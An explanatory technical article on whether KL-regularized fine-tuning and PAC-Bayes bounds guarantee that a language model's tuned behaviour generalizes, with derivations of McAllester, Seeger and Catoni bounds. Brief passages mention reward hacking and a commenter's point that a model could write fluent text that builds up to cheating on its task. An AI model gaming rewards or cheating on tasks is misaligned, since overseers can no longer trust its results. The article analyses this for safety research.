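# Does staying close to the pretrained model guarantee that tuned behaviour generalizes?

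## What is being claimed, and why would anyone believe it?

Fine-tuning is further training that teaches a general-purpose language model particular behaviours, such as answering questions, following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. Developers can train on only a tiny part of what users will later type, so fine-tuning is useful only if those behaviours carry over to other prompts. One proposed reason to expect this is that the fine-tuned model often stays close to the pretrained one. A branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes relates a learned model's error on new data to its distance from a starting point chosen beforehand. Together these suggest that a model close to its pretrained start should keep its tuned behaviour on prompts it was not trained on.

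### Pretraining and tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

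Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of further training. It keeps the next-token objective but changes the data to demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains on the model's own responses instead. People compare several responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences as a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) established the standard method with InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked responses.

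A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model that chases its score without restraint can end up producing nonsense that happens to score well. The usual RLHF objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward, π the model in training and π₀ the reference model. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β is a number the developers choose. The ideal solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the reference model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a request, and refusing earns 2.2 more reward, then β = 1 gives odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of refusing. Halving β raises the odds to about 81 to 1.

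In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) penalized GPT-2 for moving away from the pretrained model. They did this to keep its output varied, to keep it within the range where the reward model is valid, and to keep text coherent and on topic when human raters were judging only style. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives two purposes for the penalty, preserving prior knowledge and limiting reward hacking (high scores for responses that people do not want). The hope that the penalty also carries good behaviour over to unfamiliar prompts comes from learning theory, and neither paper lists it as a purpose.

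The reference model is often not the base model. For InstructGPT it was the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty covered only the last stage of training from GPT-3. The supervised stage had no such penalty. OpenAI ran it for 16 passes over the demonstrations because longer training improved human ratings, even though the loss on held-out demonstrations had begun to worsen after one pass.

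### Measuring the distance

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average log-ratio of the probabilities they give to an outcome, with the average taken over P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, or in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

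Suppose a model can either refuse a request or comply with it. The base model does each half the time, and the tuned model refuses 90% of the time. Then KL(tuned ‖ base) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits. Swapping the two models gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, although practitioners often call it one.

The asymmetry grows as compliance becomes rarer. If the base model refuses half the time and the tuned model refuses 99.9% of the time, KL(tuned ‖ base) is 0.69 nats, and it can never exceed ln 2 however rare compliance becomes. KL(base ‖ tuned) is already 2.76 nats and grows without limit. RLHF penalizes KL(tuned ‖ base), so it penalizes a model much less for giving up something the base model often did than for taking up something the base model almost never did. For a model that went from complying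 once in a thousand times to complying half the time, the penalized divergence would be 2.76 nats.

Supervised fine-tuning has no term that penalizes distance from the base model. Lambert shows that its loss equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence from the distribution of the demonstrations to the model, so it penalizes the model for giving low probability to anything in the demonstrations.

The log-ratios of the individual tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole response. To measure the output KL, developers sample a response from the model in training, compute its log-probability under both models and subtract, then average the result over many prompts from the training set. Lambert describes much of RLHF research as deciding how to use a "KL budget". One of the runs by Ziegler and colleagues aimed at 8 nats for continuations 24 tokens long. That averages a third of a nat per token,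 enough to allow nearly as large a change at every token as the shift from 50% to 90% in the example above.

### Three meanings of "generalizes"

In the narrowest sense, a model generalizes if it does about as well, on average, on fresh prompts from the same source as on its training prompts. In learning theory, the empirical risk is the average loss on the training sample, the population risk is the expected loss on fresh data from the same source, and the generalization error is the difference between them. OpenAI's main test of InstructGPT was close to a test of this kind of generalization. The prompts came through the same service as the training prompts, but from customers whose prompts were not in the training set, and raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

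People concerned with safety usually also want good behaviour on new kinds of prompt (distribution shift). The InstructGPT work has a hopeful example of this too. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet the model could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code. The evidence was thin, because OpenAI did not measure this ability quantitatively and picked the illustrative prompts by hand. It also noted that the model often replied in English to prompts in other languages.

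Tuning can improve a model on the task it was trained on while making it much worse at a variant of that task. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate by compass directions and was then tested on the same task with "left" and "right" instead. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the compass version, but per-step accuracy on the altered version fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. Reinforcement learning on the same task raised accuracy on the altered version to 91.8%.

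A third meaning is the absence of rare disasters. Suppose a tuned model gives a catastrophic response to one prompt in a million. These failures barely affect its average loss, and a test on 10,000 random prompts would have a 99% chance of missing them. But a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would produce about a hundred such responses daily. A model can perform excellently on average, on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and still fail by this standard.

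### The argument from closeness

In its shortest form, the claim under test runs as follows.

1. Tuning moves the model only a small distance from the base model.
2. A model that lies a small distance from a prior (a starting point fixed before anyone looks at the training data) has a small generalization error.
3. So the aligned behaviour that developers see in tuning persists elsewhere.

Much of the appeal of step 1 comes from how little tuning seems to need. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random projection turned into changes to all the weights of a pretrained model. They then looked for the shortest list that reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, about 200 numbers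 (less than a kilobyte) were enough to learn to judge whether two sentences paraphrase each other. Models with more parameters tended to need shorter lists. The researchers treated the length of the list as a measure of how much the task adds to what the model already contains, and used it to state generalization bounds that do not depend on the model's full size. However, their tasks were sentence classification, which is very different from a chatbot's open-ended behaviour.

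The compute figures loosely support the same view. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Lambert has described tuning as elicitation, which means drawing out abilities the base model already has, but now expects that description to hold only for lighter tuning, because frontier developers are spending increasing amounts on reinforcement learning. Compute is also a poor proxy for distance from the pretrained model, since a short run with a large step size can move a model far.

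Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) give more direct evidence in *RL's Razor*, which compares models by output KL. They found that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favours those nearest the base model, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. Step 1 therefore depends on the training method, and for some current recipes it depends entirely on this tendency of reinforcement learning. Most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of the book's companion course that the makers of the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models dropped it from their reinforcement learning. Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe in a model that works at a computer terminal, but also lowered reward, and they settled on no penalty (β = 0).

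Calling a change "small" also requires a unit of measurement. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) used bits. They compressed adaptors (small sets of trained numbers added to a frozen model) and recorded the smallest file that kept 90% of the gain from tuning. The same datasets needed files of different sizes on different base models, and even the ranking of the datasets by file size changed. How far tuning moves a model therefore depends on both the dataset and the model.

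Step 2 relies on PAC-Bayes, which researchers already use to justify tuning methods. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls a distribution centred on the pretrained model the "natural prior" and treats the KL term in the bound as a measure of deviation from pretrained behaviour. *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning* (2025) defends low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of training a small adaptor, by arguing that it keeps this term small. Whether the step is sound depends on whether real tuning meets the theorem's conditions, and on whether the theorem's KL term and the RLHF penalty measure the same distance, since the theorem compares distributions over models and the penalty compares distributions over responses.

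Step 3 depends on the word "elsewhere". In *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) computed PAC-Bayes guarantees for a four-billion-parameter model tuned by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Their guarantees cover new prompts from the training distribution, and they leave evaluation outside that domain to future work. The conclusion that matters for safety also requires generalization in the wider senses, so the argument needs some justification for moving from the narrow sense to the wider ones.

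If the whole chain held, much current practice would be easier to defend. OpenAI's researchers pointed out that having people supervise a model on every task would be too expensive, so any affordable oversight has to rely on behaviour generalizing from the cases people check to those they don't. A guarantee would also help the companies Zhu and colleagues have in mind, which hesitate to use tuned models on sensitive data without one. Some also hope that staying close to the pretrained model would make extreme behaviour rare. A LessWrong post, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, gives the example of rescuing a grandmother from a burning building. An unconstrained optimizer might blow up the building because that gets her out fastest. A model whose training changes its action probabilities as little as possible should rarely do so, unless similar strategies have worked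 for it before. A commenter on the post doubted this, arguing that the KL penalty works mostly sentence by sentence to keep the prose natural, so a model could still write long, beautiful paragraphs that lead step by step to cheating on the task.

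## What does a PAC-Bayes bound promise?

Step 2 of the argument from closeness relies on a theorem about models chosen after looking at data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high probability, a model's error on the training sample is close to its error on fresh data from the same source. "Bayes" refers to the prior, which in the theorem is a set of weights on models.

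### The problem with choosing after the fact

Suppose developers draw n prompts independently from one source and score a model's behaviour on each with a loss between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). Write R̂(h) for the empirical risk of a model h on those prompts and R(h) for its population risk. If the developers picked h before drawing the sample, the two numbers are probably close. Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that with probability at least 1 − δ

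R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.012. A model that fails on 3% of the sample fails on at most 4.2% of all prompts from that source, at 95% confidence.

Training breaks the condition because it picks the model by its performance on the sample. If 1,000 models answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. If a developer keeps the model with the best score, it still has only a 50% chance of getting an eleventh question right.

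The usual remedy is a union bound. Someone lists M candidate models in advance and allows each a failure probability of δ/M, so that the inequality holds for all of them at once with probability 1 − δ. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). The last term rises only to 0.022 for a thousand candidates and 0.029 for a million. But a neural network with a million one-bit weights has 2^1,000,000 possible settings, and the term becomes 5.9. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is no better than what random guessing or the range of the loss already ensures. Alquier describes PAC-Bayes bounds as a generalization of the union bound, with a KL divergence from the prior in place of ln M.

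### McAllester's bound

David McAllester published the classic version in 1999. With the slightly better constants that Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, derived, it runs as follows. Fix a prior P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every distribution Q over models satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) )

- n is the number of examples (at least 8), and δ is the probability that the statement fails.
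- P, the prior, is a distribution over models that does not depend on the sample.
- Q, the posterior, is any distribution over models, and the developers may choose it after seeing the sample.
- R̂(Q) and R(Q) are the empirical and population risks, averaged over models drawn at random from Q.
- KL(Q ‖ P) is the parameter KL, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q.

The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but the theorem requires no Bayesian reasoning. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) points out that the prior is a tool for analysis that the learning algorithm may ignore, and that the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. Developers can train a network however they like and then choose a posterior Q that describes the result.

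With n = 10,000, roughly the size of InstructGPT's supervised dataset, and 95% confidence, a parameter KL of 100 nats adds about 0.07 to the empirical risk. A parameter KL of 10,000 nats adds about 0.71, so a model that made no errors in training might still fail on 71% of fresh prompts. At a million nats the term is 7.1 and the bound is vacuous. These figures depend mainly on the ratio of the parameter KL to the number of examples, so with a million examples, 10,000 nats would again add only 0.07. Closeness to the prior therefore has to be judged relative to the amount of data.

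Raising the confidence level loosens the bound much less than increasing the KL divergence does. With a KL of 100 nats, lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the added term only from 0.074 to 0.077. Here δ is a probability over random draws of the sample. If a thousand teams each drew their own sample and applied the theorem at 95% confidence, on average at most 50 would get a false bound, and a team could not tell from its own sample whether it was one of them.

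R(Q) is an average over prompts from a single source. A value of 0.07 could mean that the model fails 7% of the time on every kind of prompt, or that it always fails on a particular 7% of prompts. R(Q) doesn't measure how often the model fails on prompts from any other source.

The bound also limits only the gap between the two risks. Developers who never tune the model can set Q = P, which makes the parameter KL zero and the limit on the gap as small as possible. If that model complies with half of the dangerous requests in the sample, it will comply with about half of the fresh ones. Closeness to the prior makes behaviour on the sample, good or bad, a good guide to behaviour on similar prompts. A large parameter KL does not show that a model generalizes badly, since the true gap may be far below the upper limit.

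### The proof

The proof has four steps. In these steps, d(h) = R(h) − R̂(h) is the gap of a model h, and E_S is an average over possible samples.

It begins with one fixed model. Large gaps are rare: by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the gap exceeds t in either direction is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). The quantity exp(2n·d(h)²) grows with the gap at the same rate as this probability shrinks, so its average stays under control:

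E_S[ exp(2n · d(h)²) ] ≤ 2√n

Maurer proved a slightly stronger inequality that implies this one. He first showed that losses of exactly 0 or 1 are the worst case, then wrote the average as a sum over the possible numbers of failures and estimated it with Stirling's formula for factorials.

The second step averages over the prior. The inequality holds for every fixed model, so it also holds on average for models drawn from P. Because P does not depend on the sample, the order of the two averages does not matter:

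E_S[ W(S) ] ≤ 2√n, where W(S) = E_P[ exp(2n · d(h)²) ]

Here E_P is an average over models drawn from the prior. W(S) is a single number for each sample S and does not depend on the posterior.

The third step is the change of measure, which moves from the prior to the posterior. The inequality behind it, which bears the names of Donsker and Varadhan, holds for any function f of the model and any Q with a finite KL from P:

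E_Q[ f ] ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln E_P[ exp(f) ]

To prove it, rewrite the average over P as an average over Q, weighting each model by P(h)/Q(h):

E_P[ exp(f) ] ≥ E_Q[ exp( f(h) − ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ) ] ≥ exp( E_Q[ f ] − KL(Q ‖ P) )

The first inequality allows for models that have weight under P but none under Q. The second is Jensen's inequality: the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms gives the result. Setting f = 2n·d(h)² then yields

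E_Q[ 2n · d(h)² ] ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln W(S)

This step is deterministic. The inequality holds for every sample and every Q at once, so developers may choose Q after seeing the data. A posterior can concentrate on models with unusually large gaps only by moving away from the prior. If it puts all its weight on models that together hold a millionth of the prior's weight, its parameter KL is at least ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

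The last step uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Since W(S) averages at most 2√n, it stays below 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. On those samples

E_Q[ 2n · d(h)² ] ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so 2n·(R(Q) − R̂(Q))² has the same upper bound. Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives McAllester's bound.

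### Where the proof uses its assumptions

The second step needs a prior that is independent of the sample. Rivasplata and colleagues trace this requirement to the swap of the two averages, which is not valid if P changes with S. A prior built from the sample could put all its weight on a model that had memorized the sample. With Q = P, the parameter KL and the empirical risk would both be zero, so the formula would give a low risk bound for a model that might fail on every fresh prompt. Developers can still use data to shape the prior if they compute the bound on a separate part of the data. They can also build the prior around a base model if the tuning sample wasn't used to make that model.

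The first step assumes that the samples are independent and the loss is bounded. If the 10,000 examples are 100 prompts, each copied 100 times, they carry only as much information as 100 examples, and a parameter KL of 100 nats adds 0.73 to the bound instead of 0.07. If the loss is unbounded, one prompt in a million could cause a loss of a million. That prompt would add 1 to the population risk, but a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly miss it.

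Rivasplata and colleagues stress that the change of measure and Markov's inequality need none of the three assumptions. Without those assumptions, the theorem still holds with the true average of W(S) in place of 2√n, but the difficulty is finding an upper bound for that average. Their paper finds one in some special cases, including one with an unbounded squared loss.

### Seeger's form and Catoni's form

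McAllester's bound is loose when the model makes few errors. If a model never fails on 10,000 prompts, its true failure rate is probably tiny, whereas a model that fails on half the sample could easily have a true rate a percentage point higher or lower. McAllester's bound adds the same amount in both cases. The form due to Langford and Seeger takes the difference into account by measuring the gap with the KL divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes:

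kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

where kl(q ‖ p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). To get a limit on R(Q), one searches numerically for the largest value that satisfies the inequality. The proof is the one above with n·kl in place of 2n·d², and it is this version that Maurer proved. By Pinsker's inequality, 2(q − p)² ≤ kl(q ‖ p), so Seeger's form is never looser than McAllester's.

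Catoni's form has an extra number, λ, which the developers must fix before seeing the sample:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ

Only the first step of the proof changes, with exp(λ·d(h)) in place of exp(2n·d(h)²). The ln(2√n) term disappears, so the bound can be slightly tighter than the others, but only if λ is a good guess. With n = 10,000 and a parameter KL of 100 nats, the best choice is about 2,870, which adds 0.072. Guessing 1,000 adds 0.115 and guessing 10,000 adds 0.135. Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) contains a sharper version that combines this idea with the advantage of Seeger's form at low error:

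R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −( λR̂(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ) ) / n ) ] / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) )

The next table compares the resulting limits on population risk for 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and a parameter KL of 100 nats.

| Empirical risk | McAllester | Seeger | Catoni (2007), best λ fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 15.0% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 57.1% |

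Most of the gain comes from replacing McAllester's bound with Seeger's at low error. Developers who cannot guess a good λ for Catoni's bound can try several values, which adds the logarithm of the number of values to the KL term. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) derives a version of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ at once, also with a small logarithmic term added. But *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) notes that a Catoni-type bound with the best λ gives exactly the same value as Seeger's. The advantage of Catoni's form over Seeger's therefore depends on knowing roughly what the data will show.

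Even the sharper forms of the bound need very large samples to certify that disasters are rare. Suppose developers want to certify a failure rate below one in a million. If their model has a parameter KL of 100 nats and never fails on the sample, Seeger's form requires about 113 million examples.

### The posterior that minimizes Catoni's bound

For a fixed λ, developers can ask which posterior makes the right-hand side of Catoni's first bound as small as possible. Only two of its terms depend on Q, so the task is to minimize λR̂(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P). The answer is the Gibbs posterior:

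G(h) = P(h) · exp(−λR̂(h)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the weights sum to one. The proof takes one line of algebra. For any Q,

λR̂(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ G) − ln Z

Z does not depend on Q, and KL(Q ‖ G) is zero when Q = G and positive otherwise. So G is the unique minimizer.

The Gibbs posterior starts from the prior and shifts weight towards models with low training loss. A larger λ makes the shift stronger. Suppose model A has 99% of the prior's weight and a training loss of 0.10, while model B has the remaining 1% and a loss of 0.08. With λ = 100, B's share rises only to 7%. With λ = 1,000, the odds in favour of B are about five million to one. The ideal solution of the RLHF objective has the same form, with negative reward in place of loss and 1/β in place of λ, but it assigns weights to responses rather than to whole models.

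The theorem does not require the Gibbs posterior, which is hard to sample from when the models are large networks. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021 preprint) suggests restricting Q to a convenient family, such as Gaussian distributions, and minimizing the bound within that family.

### A single deterministic model

Developers usually deploy one model, not a distribution over models. In that case Q puts all its weight on a single h, and the average in the definition of the parameter KL has only one term:

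KL(Q ‖ P) = 1 · ln( 1/P(h) ) = ln( 1/P(h) )

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the weight the prior gave to the model that training produced. If the prior gives M candidates equal weight, this is ln M, the same penalty as in the union bound. An unequal prior lowers the penalty for some models and raises it for others, because the weights have to sum to one.

We can restate this in terms of file size by using a code. Before seeing the sample, we choose a way of writing models as bit strings in which no complete string is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the values 2^(−length) for these strings sum to at most one, so they can serve as prior weights. A model h with a string of ℓ bits then has ln(1/P(h)) = ℓ · ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit, so the parameter KL becomes the model's description length in nats.

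The decoder that turns the bits back into a model can be enormous, as long as it does not depend on the sample. Lamb and colleagues include the frozen pretrained network in it, so the string only has to describe what tuning changed. The condition on the strings adds little length. With their code, a compressed file of 1,000 bits takes 1,016. Developers can also try many training set-ups and keep the best. If they need to record which of K set-ups they used, that takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, or ten bits for a thousand set-ups.

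For the bound to be useful, the change to the model must fit in a small file. With 10,000 examples, a change stored in 18 bytes (100 nats) adds 0.07 to the empirical risk under McAllester's bound, and one stored in 1.8 kilobytes (10,000 nats) adds 0.71. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta needed about 200 numbers to teach RoBERTa-Large to recognize paraphrases. At 32 bits each, those numbers take 800 bytes, or about 4,400 nats, which would add 0.47 with the same 10,000 examples. Even a change that is tiny beside hundreds of millions of weights can therefore be too large for a useful guarantee, unless the developers have more data or compress the numbers further.

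The point-mass calculation fails if the prior is continuous, because a continuous distribution gives zero weight to any exact list of weights and the KL is then infinite. One solution is to round the weights, as a file must. The other is to spread Q out by adding random noise to the trained weights. If P and Q are Gaussian distributions with the same noise level σ in every direction, centred on the starting weights w₀ and the trained weights w, then

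KL(Q ‖ P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

This formula is closest to the everyday idea of distance from the starting weights. If a million weights each move by a tenth of σ, the parameter KL is 5,000 nats. If each moves by a full σ, it is 500,000. Adding more noise lowers the KL for the same movement, but the noisy model must still perform well on the sample. The bound is therefore smallest for networks that still perform well when a lot of noise is added to their weights.

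### The first useful bounds for neural networks

For years these bounds were vacuous for networks with more weights than training examples. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used the Gaussian approach to obtain nonvacuous bounds for such networks. They trained networks of between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights on 55,000 images to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They then centred a Gaussian on the trained weights and adjusted its centre and the noise on each weight by gradient descent to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound.

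With Seeger's form, their bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%, compared with a 50% error rate from guessing. The parameter KL ranged from about 5,100 to 8,600 nats, or 0.09 to 0.16 nats per image. For the network with the lowest bound, McAllester's form would have given about 24% instead of 16%.

They also trained a network on random labels, which it memorized almost perfectly. Its parameter KL was about 201,000 nats, and the bound was necessarily vacuous because random labels leave nothing to generalize. The other networks had the same kind of architecture and fitted their training labels about as well, so this is good evidence that the KL term can separate learning from memorizing, at least in this simple task.

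Dziugaite and Roy centred their prior on the random weights from which training had started, and got much better bounds than by centring it on zero. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, for instance after swapping two hidden units, and training tends to end near the one that matches its starting point. Measuring distance from the start therefore improved the bounds even though the starting weights contained no knowledge. A pretrained model should be an even better centre, and researchers have since computed bounds for language models using priors centred on one.

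The guarantee covers only networks whose weights get fresh random noise at every use, and this noise raised the test error from under 2% to a little over 3%. The bounds were also several times larger than the limits of around 3% that Dziugaite and Roy obtained by testing the noisy networks on held-out images. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) reports that test-set bounds also gave better guarantees on very small artificial datasets, even when the prior and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound were numerically optimized. A test set is therefore the better choice for a developer who only wants a limit on the error and has data to spare. PAC-Bayes bounds, however, let developers use all their data for training, and they connect generalization to a property of the learned model.

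Later work narrowed the gap. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior on part of the data and computed the bound on the rest, which gave a bound of 2.8% for a digit classifier with a test error of about 2%, according to the preprint of Alquier's tutorial. Other guarantees don't depend on distance from a prior. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) divides the input space into regions and counts the data points in each to compute non-vacuous bounds for image classifiers with up to 600 million weights. For one large network with a validation error of 20%, the bound was 30%. The formula contains no prior and no KL term, so two networks with equal training error get the same guarantee even if one has moved much further from its starting weights.

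## Is the KL penalty in tuning the KL term in the bound?

RLHF subtracts a KL divergence from the reward, and a PAC-Bayes bound adds one to the training loss. The argument that staying close to the pretrained model guarantees generalization works only if these are the same quantity, or if the first at least limits the second. But the penalty compares distributions over responses, while the bound compares distributions over models.

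### Two objectives of the same form

For one prompt x, KL-penalized tuning looks for the distribution over responses that maximizes

E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

For a fixed λ, the posterior with the lowest Catoni bound minimizes

λ · R̂(Q) + KL( Q ‖ P )

Dividing the first expression by −β gives −(1/β) · E_π[r] + KL(π ‖ π₀). We minimize this expression, and it matches the second expression term by term.

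In symbols, the ideal solution of the first problem is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The name for this reweighting is exponential tilting. The proof that it is optimal is short. Taking logarithms gives r = β · ln(π*/π₀) + β · ln Z, and substituting that for r in the objective gives

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, on the conditions that β is positive, rewards have an upper limit, and the tuned model gives no probability to responses that the reference model rules out. Fan also notes that the usual reinforcement learning algorithms only approximate this objective, so a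 real tuned model need not reach π*.

The calculation treats each prompt separately. The objective is an average over the tuning prompts, so the distribution of responses to any other prompt does not affect it. But a real network's response to such a prompt depends on its weights, which training on the tuning prompts changes. The formula for π* contains no weights, so it cannot predict that response.

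### Tuning as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the optimum as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is a prior over texts, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. By the identity above, maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π*). This is variational inference, which approximates a posterior that is hard to compute with the closest distribution in a convenient family. Here, the family is all the distributions the network can represent.

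Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. In practice, language models trained on reward alone lose fluency and variety, as other researchers have seen in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. Korbak and colleagues credit the success of RLHF to KL minimization rather than reward maximization, because methods that minimize a KL divergence to a target distribution but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning get comparable results.

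Their account also separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Suppose developers want a chatbot that never curses but otherwise talks as before. The target is the original distribution with every text that contains a curse removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The developers can tune the network to approximate this target, or leave it unchanged and discard any response that contains a curse.

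The authors concede that the Bayesian account does not predict why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the output KL in RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues. The account also offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

Fan calls the optimum a "Gibbs posterior over outputs", whereas the Gibbs posterior of PAC-Bayes theory is a distribution over hypotheses.

| | KL-penalized tuning | PAC-Bayes bound |
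|---|---|---|
| The distributions cover | responses to a prompt | models |
| Starting point | the reference model's responses | a prior fixed before the sample |
| Weight shifts towards | responses with high reward | models with low loss on the sample |
| Number of examples | does not appear | divides the KL term |

In the Bayesian reading of RLHF, the reward is given. The formula for π* is the same whether the reward model overfitted a hundred comparisons or learned well from a million. A PAC-Bayes bound addresses this kind of uncertainty, but describing tuning as "Bayesian inference" does not provide such a bound.

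Fan uses both kinds of posterior. In the first part, on few-shot learning, a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. The posterior there is over possible tasks, each a function from inputs to distributions over outputs, and the ideal prediction averages over those functions. In the part on RLHF, the posterior is over responses. The generalization guarantees that Fan cites from Wakayama and Suzuki belong to the few-shot part.

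### The distance between two networks

The most direct way to apply the theorem to tuning is to put all of P's probability on the base model and all of Q's on the tuned model. The parameter KL is then log(1/0), which is infinite, even if training changed a single weight by one part in a billion and no response changed noticeably. Storing the weights with limited precision does not help, because P still gives zero probability to every setting except the original one. A finite parameter KL requires a prior that spreads its probability over other models in advance.

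One repair is the Gaussian noise that Dziugaite and Roy used, centred here on the base weights. If P and Q have different noise levels, the squared-distance formula for the parameter KL gains extra terms. For a single weight with prior variance v and posterior variance s,

KL = ½ · [ (w − w₀)²/v + s/v − 1 + ln(v/s) ]

If the tuned weights tolerate only half as much variance as the prior has, each weight adds 0.097 nats to the bound's KL term even when it has not moved, or 97 million nats in total for a model with a billion weights. To keep the term small, the tuned network must therefore stay close to the base weights and also keep working under about as much noise as the prior contains.

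The other repair is a code for adaptors, which turns the parameter KL into the file size of the change to the base model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, do this for models tuned by reinforcement learning. Their bound depends only on the file's length and the model's performance on the sample, so they can use any training method that produces a small file. They first train a teacher model with an ordinary, much larger adaptor, then train a student with a tiny adaptor to imitate it. Penalizing output KL during training is optional, and output KL does not appear in the bound. The adaptor must be very small, though. Lamb and colleagues got vacuous bounds for ordinary LoRA adaptors on safety classifiers, and useful ones only after heavy compression.

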